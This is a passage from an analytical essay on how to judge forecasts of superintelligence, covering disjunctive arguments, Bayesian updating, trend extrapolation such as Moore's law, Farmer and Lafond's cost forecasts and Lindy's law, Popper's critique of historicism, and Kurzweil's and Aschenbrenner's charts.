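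In a *Guardian* review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) lists Malthus and Yudkowsky himself among the prophets of catastrophe who were wrong. Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone with a poor record can still be right. The record is a reason to look for the conserved quantity, or whatever is supposed to serve the same purpose.

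Yudkowsky often argues instead that many paths lead to the same outcome. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he describes asking whether a possibility is "allowed to happen" or prohibited, rather than what will happen. Critics say that such arguments can't be refuted, because whenever somebody rules out one path to superintelligence, proponents suggest another.

An argument that an outcome could come about by any of several routes can be falsified a piece at a time, provided that its author lists the routes beforehand. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. If researchers show that one route is a dead end, it falls to 59 per cent, and it keeps falling as they close the others. If the author can add a new route after each failure, the total never falls. The 20 per cent estimate also needs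 support.

Endpoint arguments help much less with dates. Yudkowsky wrote in the fire-alarm essay that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a big development "whenever it happens", but can rarely predict its timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead. If he was right, the ice cube example doesn't support the claim that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and people who make that claim need other evidence, such as a trend.

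### Sumpter and Häggström

In October 2013, Olle Häggström and David Sumpter argued about whether claims about superintelligence belong to science. Häggström, a statistician, invited Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to write for his blog. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) found no logical mistake in the arguments for an intelligence explosion but objected that they had no connection to data.

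Sumpter imagines a Mesopotamian 5,000 years ago who sees the first chariot roll past and predicts railways, aircraft and bombs that destroy whole cities. Her neighbours tell her she is talking nonsense, and he thinks they are right, even though her predictions came true. A passing chariot is very little evidence for flying machines. It is much better evidence that someone could build a four-wheeled wagon for the harvest, and that is what she should work on.

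The next day Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied that a hypothesis can be scientific without a direct test, as long as we can deduce it from things we have tested. His example was a newborn baby immersed for thirty minutes in fuming nitric acid. Nobody has run the experiment, but we know the result from chemistry and physiology. Climate scientists likewise project the distant future from measurable processes such as the greenhouse effect. He thought that reasoning about an intelligence explosion also drew on data, including the growth of computer hardware and the fact that nature has produced intelligence at least once, though he admitted that climate science was far better supported.

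Häggström also attacked what he took to be Sumpter's other claim, that an intelligence explosion is very improbable because it is much harder than engineers' current projects. His counterexample was a half-marathon in Gothenburg, which he had finished on all sixteen of his attempts. He put his chance of completing the next one at 0.97 and his chance of completing its first 500 metres at 0.995, so finishing the whole race was only slightly less probable despite being many times harder.

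Sumpter answered in the comments that he had never called the explosion improbable and had said only that he didn't know. He thought the half-marathon example supported his side, because sixteen finishes and the records of many other runners provide a tested model. For an intelligence explosion, he could write down any number of models, each with many quantities that nobody could estimate. Some would produce an explosion and some wouldn't, and the data could not show which were right.

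Sumpter accepted that hypotheses lie on a spectrum from firmly grounded to groundless, and said he used "nonsense" for anything below a threshold, such as a research funder has to set. Häggström accepted that research on the subject was "very poor" compared with established sciences, but he thought the stakes justified some funding, and noted that climate research received at least a thousand times as much. In the end they agreed to disagree about how much deduction is acceptable in a science for each piece of data.

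Sumpter had a good test for this, which was to compare how much space Darwin's *Origin of Species* and an article on the intelligence explosion each give to evidence. Häggström's nitric acid example passes that test because other people have checked every link in the deduction. Häggström himself identified the weak link in the argument for an explosion, which was that nobody knew how much further improvement a machine would get from each improvement in its own intelligence. If one improvement leads on average to less than one more of the same size, progress fades out, and if it leads to more than one, progress accelerates.

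The philosopher David Thorstad has since examined the arguments one by one, treating them as claims that evidence could support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he found that many of Bostrom's examples described rapid improvement without giving evidence that it would happen, and that others restated the hypothesis. Thorstad's analysis supports Häggström by showing that the subject is open to ordinary scrutiny, but his conclusion is closer to Sumpter's.

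### Evidence in degrees

Kokotajlo, Sumpter and Häggström all reason in terms of probability, and they share a rule for doing so. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after someone has seen evidence *E*:

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Bayes' theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0 refutes the hypothesis in Popper's sense. Most evidence shifts the odds without refuting the hypothesis.

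Suppose Carla thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2035, or odds of 3 to 7. She decides to watch whether, by the end of next year, an AI system can finish a certain month-long engineering project without help. She gives this an 80 per cent chance if superintelligence is coming by 2035 and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the system succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so her odds become 12 to 7, or about 63 per cent. If it fails, the ratio is 20 to 80, so her odds become 3 to 28, or about 10 per cent. Either result would change her estimate a lot without proving or refuting the claim.

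The size of Carla's update depends on the 80 and the 20. A sceptic might say that such systems are about as likely to manage long engineering projects whether or not superintelligence is near, and put the figures at 50 and 40. With those figures, success would raise Carla's probability only from 30 to 35 per cent. Bayes' rule can't settle which figures are right, but using it makes the two of them state their disagreement before the result comes in.

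Some theories give every outcome the same probability. For example, three people might be watching the growth of some measure of AI ability. One expects a steady trend and one a plateau. The third is sure that superintelligence will come but thinks every path there is equally likely. An onlooker initially gives each theory a one-third chance. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the probability the theory gave to that outcome, and the second is the onlooker's confidence in the theory after seeing the outcome.

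| Growth next year | Steady trend | Plateau | Any path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 5% → 7% | 40% → 57% | 25% → 36% |
| Slows | 10% → 13% | 45% → 56% | 25% → 31% |
| Keeps its pace | 55% → 61% | 10% → 11% | 25% → 28% |
| Speeds up | 30% → 50% | 5% → 8% | 25% → 42% |

If growth keeps its pace, for instance, the three figures add up to 90, and the steady trend's share is 55 of that, or 61 per cent. The any-path theory starts at 33 per cent and ends between 28 and 42 per cent whatever happens, while the steady trend can end anywhere from 7 to 61 per cent.

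Each year that growth keeps its pace favours the steady trend over the any-path theory by 55 to 25, or 2.2 to 1. If each year counts as separate evidence, five such years favour the steady trend by about 52 to 1. The any-path theory would do better in the long run if growth kept changing, for example by slowing one year and keeping its pace the next, because each of its rivals would then do badly in half the years.

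He can fairly point out that superintelligence might still arrive at the end of a steady trend, so these years haven't refuted the part he cares about most. But they have given him no reason to be surer of it, because he would have expected it just as firmly after any other five years. Barnett and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a theory with no early predictions must be false or empty, but they are right that its believers can't cite events as support for it and that all their confidence must come from their original argument.

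## The case that a long trend is good evidence

Forecasters usually get dates from trends, and they often start their defense of the method with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled roughly every year. He predicted that this would continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He later called the prediction "a wild extrapolation". In 1975 he lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, starting from about 1980.

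Engineers have stayed close to that second rate for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a graphics processor that Nvidia launched in early 2025 has 92.2 billion. That is just over 25 doublings in 53 years, or one every 2.1 years. Some of the increase came from making chips larger, and the pace has slowed since about 2010. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said at the end of 2023 that doublings were taking closer to three years.

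Anyone who extrapolated the speed of a single processor core did much worse. That speed rose by 52 per cent a year between 1986 and 2003, but by only 7 per cent a year between 2011 and 2018, largely because very small transistors leak current and overheat. In 2000, a chart of either quantity would have looked equally trustworthy.

### Planning for the trend

Many people think Moore's law held partly because the industry planned for it. To make a new generation of chips, a manufacturer needs new lenses, chemicals and design software, which come from different suppliers and have to be ready at the same time. Until 2016, experts from the semiconductor industries of the United States, Europe and East Asia wrote a shared roadmap of what chip makers would need up to fifteen years ahead. Each company could then invest expecting the others to be ready, and each had reason to fear falling behind its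 rivals if it didn't keep up the pace.

A forecaster can rely on a target that people work to hit, even though it is not a law of nature. Their planning is a reason to expect the trend to continue, and it also suggests what would end the trend. The most advanced chip-making machines have doubled in cost about every four years, so the trend in chips should stop when companies can no longer afford the next step or no longer want it.

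Some AI trends have similar support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, lists three inputs to forecasts that have real predictive value: growth in computing power, which depends on the economics of hardware; capital investment, since investors lose money when they are wrong; and scaling laws, the regular way in which AI models improve as developers add computing power and data. If a company has already paid for a data centre due to open in two years, part of the trend's growth over that period is already funded.

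But Moore's law is only one trend, and people remember it because it lasted. Finding out how well extrapolation works in general requires testing it on many technologies.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tried it on the costs of products as varied as transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a product's cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

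log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The fixed amount μ is the drift. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures their typical size.

A random walk differs from a straight line fitted to the points on a logarithmic chart. With a fitted line, each year's value misses the line by a random amount that doesn't affect later years. In a random walk, a bad year changes the starting point for every later year. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by a fifth, a forecaster using a random walk continues the trend from the higher price and doesn't expect the price to return to the old line.

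Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and forecasts the cost τ years ahead. Part of the forecast error comes from the τ yearly shocks still to come. Each has variance σ², and the variances of independent shocks add, so together they contribute τσ² to the variance of the error.

The rest of the error comes from the slope. The estimated drift is an average of *m* yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/*m*. A mistake in the slope grows in proportion to the lead time, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or τ²σ²/*m*. Past shocks, which caused the mistake in the slope, are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add:

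variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. For shorter lead times, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks, and for longer ones, most of it comes from the slope. In a thirty-year forecast from ten years of data, the slope accounts for three quarters of the variance.

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of changes in the logarithm of the price, with a drift of −0.10 a year and a σ of 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is $0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15. The variance is 0.0225 × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76. A 95 per cent range extends about two standard deviations each way, which means dividing or multiplying the central forecast by about 4.6, so it runs from $0.03 to $0.69.

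To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond picked past dates, estimated the drift and σ from the five yearly changes before each date, forecast every later year in the record, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The other 53 yielded 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to twenty years.

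The errors grew with lead time as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so the error bars should be about 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that a bad year tends to follow another bad year. They added one number for how much of each year's shock carries over into the next. When they set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every lead time.

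They chose 0.63 because it fitted those same errors, which makes the match less impressive. Their estimates of the carry-over from the technologies' own records averaged about 0.25, too low to explain the errors fully. Still, they adjusted only one number to fit twenty lead times, and there might have been no value that worked.

The table applies both versions to solar panels. The figures are dollars per watt, and the ranges should contain the true price 95 per cent of the time.

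| Years after 2013 | Central forecast | Range, independent shocks | Range, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.24 to 1.02 | 0.19 to 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 1.29 |
| 17 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.02 to 1.18 |
| 33 | 0.03 | below 0.01 to 0.35 | below 0.01 to 0.84 |

Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent, assuming persistent shocks. The chance would be between 1 and 2 per cent with independent shocks.

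Their choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. They dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They chose by looking at each technology's whole record, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. The test therefore measures how well extrapolation works for technologies that went on to improve overall. Some of the remaining 53 do have sudden changes of trend, and the measured errors include their effect. At lead times beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although there was much less data.

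A different rule would probably have led to similar mistakes. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from this rule with those from the generalised Moore's law. In the vast majority of cases, the two erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Most of the error seems to come from surprises in the technologies themselves, so switching between the two rules wouldn't remove it.

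### Error bars from the record

The error bars on a trend like this come from the same record as the trend. The scatter of past yearly changes gives σ, the length of the record gives *m*, and the forecaster has to accept the resulting range before the outcome is known. Experts' forecasts often have no such check. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

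A stated range also makes the forecast testable, and the same method can give a range of dates. Farmer and Lafond used it to forecast when solar panels would become cheaper than an imagined competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price stayed level on average. Solar panels would have an even chance of being cheaper after about eleven years, because a price that falls by a tenth a year takes that long to fall by two thirds. Making the competitor's price more erratic widened the range of likely dates without moving the central one.

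Suppose that some measure of AI ability has doubled every year for seven years and behaves like the costs Farmer and Lafond studied. That is a big assumption, since they tested only costs. In their data, technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, and their fitted line gives a σ of about 0.55 for something that doubles every year. For a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.30 × (5 + 25/7), or about 2.6, and the standard deviation is about 1.6. The central forecast is five doublings, or 32 times today's level, with a 95 per cent range from 1.3 times to nearly 800 times.

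This wide range is more useful for predicting dates when it is converted into time. The upper and lower limits are each about four and a half doublings from the central forecast, or four and a half years of growth at the usual rate. A forecaster who expects the measure to reach some level in 2031 should therefore allow for any date from roughly 2027 to 2036, and for a somewhat wider range if the shocks persist. The trend is weak evidence for a claim about a particular year, but much better evidence for a claim about the next ten or fifteen years.

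### How long a trend should last

These error bars allow for shocks, but anyone who extends the central forecast still assumes that the old rate will continue. A common objection is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* in May 2026. He agreed that no trend lasts for ever. The airspeed record, for example, rose through several kinds of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. But knowing that a trend must end doesn't tell us when. Alexander listed forecasters who had wrongly expected various trends to flatten immediately, including a team that fitted curves to METR's chart of AI abilities.

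He argued that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. For people who don't understand the cause, he recommended Lindy's law as a default. This is the rule that a thing will, on average, last about as long again as it already has.

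Alexander gives the example of geysers with signs showing when they last erupted. You would be astonished to see a geyser erupt in the next hour if its last eruption was 100,000 years ago, but you might well wait for one that erupted ten minutes ago.

The rule follows from the assumption that you have arrived at a random moment. Suppose a trend is *t* years old and will last *T* years in total. If the present is equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life, the fraction already over, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *s* years if *T* is less than *t* + *s*, which is the same as saying that *t*/*T* is greater than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*), so:

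chance that the trend ends within *s* more years = *s*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the trend will continue for as long as it already has. For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 60/70, or 86 per cent. For the other geyser, it is less than one in 800 million.

Alexander dated the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. He put the chance that it ends within two years at 22 per cent, which is 2/(7 + 2). The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, and he said he didn't know what that would mean for AI.

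The figure also depends on what "on average" means. Under this formula the median remaining life is seven years, but the mean is infinite because a few trends last for an extremely long time. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from other civilisations might last, proves that lifetimes follow a steeper curve if the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If that mean equals the present age, the chance of surviving *s* more years is the square of *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 per cent.

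### Testing the random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied the same reasoning to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, a third to three times its age. It came down twenty years later. The physicist Carlton Caves quoted Gott's account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, which criticised the rule.

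One success for an even bet is little evidence, and Caves (2008) argued in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the derivation was wrong. He accepted that if you come across something in progress without knowing its age, you are as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second. Once you learn its age, though, your forecast should depend on how long you already expected such things to last. Suppose you walk into a lecture at a random moment, knowing that all lectures there last an hour. If somebody tells you that it began fifty minutes ago, you know it will end in ten minutes. The formula gives only a 10/60, or 17 per cent, chance that it will end within that time.

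Caves's own example was the Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Treating them as an average club among thirty would have given about 26 per cent. They won in 2005. Caves concluded that the rule should be used only for things with no identifiable time scale of their own.

AI progress may well have such a time scale. Alexander noted that the forecasters who study its causes think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for a few more years, but are less sure what comes after. He offered the rule to people who don't trust those forecasters.

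The rule has another justification, which doesn't assume that we are observing the trend at a random moment. Ord (2023) showed in *The Lindy Effect* that the longer something has lasted, the longer we can expect it to continue, even if its chance of ending each year is constant or rising, provided that we are unsure how high that chance is. Similarly, if a die has an unknown number of sides, each roll without a 1 lengthens the expected wait for one. If a trend has a constant chance of ending and we initially treat every possible rate as equally likely, the result is exactly *s*/(*t* + *s*).

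Caves's main point still holds, because the answer depends on what we believed beforehand. Someone who already thought that most technological trends end within a decade would put the chance higher than 22 per cent. Ord also noted that experiments have confirmed the effect for some kinds of thing but not for others.

The choice of start date matters at least as much. Alexander also mentioned 2017 as the year of OpenAI's first GPT model, though OpenAI released it in 2018. He called the more popular date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The table shows the formula's results for these and other possible start dates, counting from 2026.

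| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts over 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, neural networks win at image recognition | 14 | 12.5% | 58% |
| 2017, Alexander's earlier date | 9 | 18% | 47% |
| 2019, the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% | 41% |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 2024, models trained to reason at length | 2 | 50% | 17% |

Each of these dates is defensible, but people who chose different ones would make forecasts for the next two years that differ by a factor of four. The problem gets worse if they choose the date after looking at the chart, because anyone can find a recent bend and start counting from there.

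The 22 per cent also covers AI progress speeding up, because Alexander wrote of a trend "changing shape". If there is any chance of acceleration, the chance that progress will slow down must be lower than 22 per cent.

Alexander argued that people who claim AI will never reach some alarming level should either explain their model of the causes or accept Lindy's law as their default. This is a good reply to a sceptic who expects the trend to flatten now merely because it must flatten some day. But Lindy's law also implies an even chance that the trend will change by 2033, so anyone who accepts it should not be confident that the trend will continue.

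### The reply to Pinker

In October 2026 Alexander made a simpler argument in an open letter to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans and on to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

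Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and he expected GPT-9 to improve on GPT-6 in the same way. He argued that if this continues, the machines must eventually overtake people. He granted that the improvement will level off at some point, but saw no convincing reason to expect that to happen just below the human level. The machines are good at some things and bad at others, but he expected that if they kept improving, they would eventually overtake people even at the machines' weakest skills.

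Alexander supported the idea of a single quantity with a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. By his account, it found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. People may disagree about whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than either.

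The cruise ship example shows that "more intelligent than a human" has a meaning, but not that anyone will build such an AI. A quantity can rise at every step and never pass a given level. If the human level is 100 and each generation of AI closes half the remaining distance to it, the scores might run 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, always improving but never reaching 100.

Alexander answers that the ceiling could be anywhere, so it would be a coincidence if it fell in the gap between today's machines and people. How unlikely that is depends on the range of possible ceilings. Suppose today's best machine scores 60 and people score 100. If the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 1,000, the chance that it falls below the human level is about 4 per cent. If the range is only 60 to 200, the chance is about 29 per cent. A sceptic could also argue that a ceiling near the human level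 would be no coincidence, because AI models learn largely from text that people wrote.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't give a date. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-6 in September 2026, three generations in a little over six years. At that pace, GPT-9 would arrive around the end of 2032. But GPT-6 came only thirteen months after GPT-5, and at that pace GPT-9 would arrive around the end of 2029. OpenAI also decides what to call its models, so we can't tell from the numbering whether GPT-7 or GPT-15 would be the first to surpass people at everything.

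The argument does imply that GPT-7 will be better than GPT-6, which people can check soon. If it is, that will be evidence against the view that progress would stop at GPT-6. It will be much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030 or by 2060, because people who expect either date also expect GPT-7 to be better.

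## The case that a plotted trend proves little

Forecasts based on chip densities, solar panel prices or the numbering of GPT models assume that past growth will continue. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that people who assume this often mistake a trend for a law.

### Trends and laws

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's example of a law, which is that a thread of a certain material and thickness breaks under a weight of more than a pound. The law covers every such thread, and people can test it on as many as they like. Anyone who knows the law and sees a two-pound weight on the thread can predict that it will break.

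A trend describes one stretch of history, and nobody can run history again to see whether it always goes that way. A trend also depends on causes that can change. A population, for example, stops growing once births no longer outnumber deaths. Popper thought Marx's trend towards an "accumulation of means of production" would hardly persist in a rapidly shrinking population.

Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought astronomers could predict eclipses unconditionally only because they combine laws with observations that the right conditions hold, and because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. By this standard, a forecaster who extends a trend line without naming the conditions it depends on is making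 a prophecy, however good the data are.

Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about. An explained trend will last as long as its conditions do. He complained that believers in a favourite trend could not imagine the conditions under which it would disappear, and called this a "poverty of imagination". Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, added that even when we know some of the conditions, we can't be sure that we have considered them all. That is also true of bridges and aeroplanes, and engineers still make useful predictions about those.

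His other argument is harder for AI forecasters to answer. Nobody can predict today what they will discover tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it. History depends on discoveries, so nobody can predict its course scientifically. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes a preface in which Popper allowed that economists, for example, could still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. But he ruled out predicting developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, as progress in AI plainly does.

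Forecasters who extrapolate trends can reply that they predict the pace of discovery, not its content. Gordon Moore did not know which inventions would shrink the transistor, and an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. This is a good reply, but the insurer has records of millions of houses, while an AI forecaster has only one history of AI progress.

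### The conditions behind AI progress

AI forecasters do name the conditions their trends depend on. In a comment on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader lists computing power, algorithms, data, and financial and human capital. The reader thinks developers can make up for a shortage of one with more of another, for example by using computing power to generate data. In August 2024 the research institute Epoch AI examined electricity, chip manufacturing, data and the time signals take to travel between chips, and concluded that training runs could probably keep growing at their recent pace until 2030.

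| Condition | What has to continue | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories produce far more AI chips each year | New plants come too late, or a war stops production |
| Money | Investors pay for ever larger training runs | Revenue disappoints them |
| Power | Data centres get enough electricity | Grids and power stations can't expand fast enough |
| Data | Developers find or generate new training material | Human writing runs out and machine-made data is a poor substitute |
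| Research labour | Researchers keep finding better methods | Ideas get harder to find faster than laboratories can add researchers |

Some of these conditions limit how long the trend can last, and a chart that shows only the line leaves them out. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, it will cost $243 billion after five years and about $6.6 trillion after eight, roughly a fifth of what the American economy produces in a year. Someone who extends a line of AI progress for twenty years must therefore expect something other than spending to drive most of that progress.

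### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil's best-known chart, from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, covers about four billion years. Each point is an event, such as the first cells or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

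Kurzweil chose the events himself. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on his website, lists his sources, from studies of ancient rocks in Greenland to the Computer History Museum's timeline. These sources support the dates but do not explain his choice of events. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) questions why the chart includes the personal computer but not spaceflight. The biologist PZ Myers pointed out that the early biological milestones belong to the ancestry of cows as much as to ours, so for billions of years the trend toward the singularity would have applied equally to cows.

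For a second chart, Kurzweil used 27 milestones that the forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled from encyclopaedias, popular science books and a museum timeline. Korotayev (2018) reprints the list in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. The table shows six of the milestones and the time between each one and the next milestone on the full list.

| Milestone | Years ago | Years to the next | Gap as a share of age |
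|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 50% |
| Cambrian explosion of animal life | 430 million | 220 million | 51% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Printing press, Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Over the whole list, the gap averages 54 per cent of the event's age. If the gap is always *k* times the age, then

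log gap = log age + log *k*

which is a straight line with a slope of 1. The chart is straight because each milestone is roughly half as old as the one before.

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that the people who make such lists cause this pattern without meaning to. They want to cover a very long time and include recent events that readers care about, so they spread their choices evenly over powers of ten, with a few from the last hundred years, a few from the last thousand, and so on. Someone in 1600 would have named many great events of the previous century, which we now sum up as "the Reformation". Modis's list also depends heavily on how he grouped events. He counted the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik as one milestone, but he could have counted them as six.

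Anyone can make such a chart about their own life. Suppose a woman writes that she started work 32 years ago, married 16 years ago, had a child 8 years ago, changed jobs 4 years ago, moved house 2 years ago and got a dog last year. The gaps are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, so the points form a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes, which seems to show that major events in her life will soon come infinitely fast. Ten years ago she could have drawn the same line with other events.

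Logarithmic axes also hide errors. According to Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a chart with two logarithmic axes is "extraordinarily forgiving". On a chart 20 centimetres tall that covers ten powers of ten, doubling a value moves the point only six millimetres. Kurzweil supported his other curves with R², a statistic that is usually close to 1 when points lie near a line. In an essay that Reconcilosophy (2018) reposted, Modis objected that a high R² doesn't show that a curve is the right one. The gaps between his own milestones vary from 34 to 90 per cent of the event's age, yet R² is above 0.99 because those differences are tiny compared with the billions of years on the axis.

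Kurzweil's first chart ended with events about thirty years old. Kevin Drum extended it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a chart of this type, since a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't show the future. He wrote that the chart showed only that change had sped up in the past, and that he used charts with an ordinary time axis for forecasts. He was right about the mathematics, but it follows that nobody can use the chart, which is called "Countdown to Singularity", to predict when the singularity will happen.

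Korotayev has a better answer to the charge of selection. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of turning points at about the same time, without knowing of Modis's or using any of the same sources. The two lists have few dates in common. Yet when Korotayev fitted a curve to each, he got almost the same formula, with the rate of change becoming infinite in 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's.

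This shows that Modis did not simply invent the pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern exists in history. If list makers pick the same number of events for each tenfold step back in time, two of them working in the same years should arrive at the same curve and at a date slightly after they finished. A real pattern in history and this habit of selection both predict what Korotayev found, so his result barely favours either. To tell them apart, someone would have to fix a rule for what counts as a milestone and then collect the events without knowing how they would plot.

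Korotayev doesn't accept Kurzweil's forecast either. He thinks the date marks when progress begins to slow, and he compares it with a formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960. In a simplified version, the population in millions is 215,000 divided by the number of years left until 2027. This gives 3.8 billion for 1970, which is about right, and 31 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion people. The formula had fitted a thousand years of data, but it failed when families began to have fewer children.

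Besides this chart, Kurzweil uses many charts of computing power to argue for 2045. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 per cent accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that some independent estimates were much lower.

### Aschenbrenner's school ages

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

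His graph shows "effective compute" on a logarithmic axis. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold. He estimated that it had grown by 4.5 to 6 powers of ten from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another 3 to 6 over the following four years, with a best guess of about 5.

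A second vertical axis has labels instead of numbers. GPT-2 is level with "preschooler", GPT-3 with "elementary schooler" and GPT-4 with "smart high schooler". The line reaches a higher label, the automated AI researcher, in about 2027 or 2028.

Some evidence supports the label on GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model beat most students on many school exams and scored around the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the 10th. But these results measure only exam performance. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 could not learn a job over several months, as a teenager can.

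The greater difficulty is that the second axis has no unit. On the first axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples of effective compute. Nobody has defined the distance between a preschooler and an elementary schooler, so we can't work out how far above the high schooler a researcher belongs. Aschenbrenner placed the first three labels by judging whom existing models resembled, but he had no model to look at for the fourth. Someone else might have drawn the same line but called GPT-3 a professor, judging by knowledge of facts, or put GPT-4 below the preschooler, judging by the ability to learn from a single mistake.

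*Singularity missed* (Piekniewski, 2024) makes this objection to a chart on which Kurzweil matched computing power to the brains of various animals. Defenders usually say the labels might need to move a little along the curve, changing the predicted date by a year or two. Piekniewski complains that they rarely ask whether brains belong on the chart at all.

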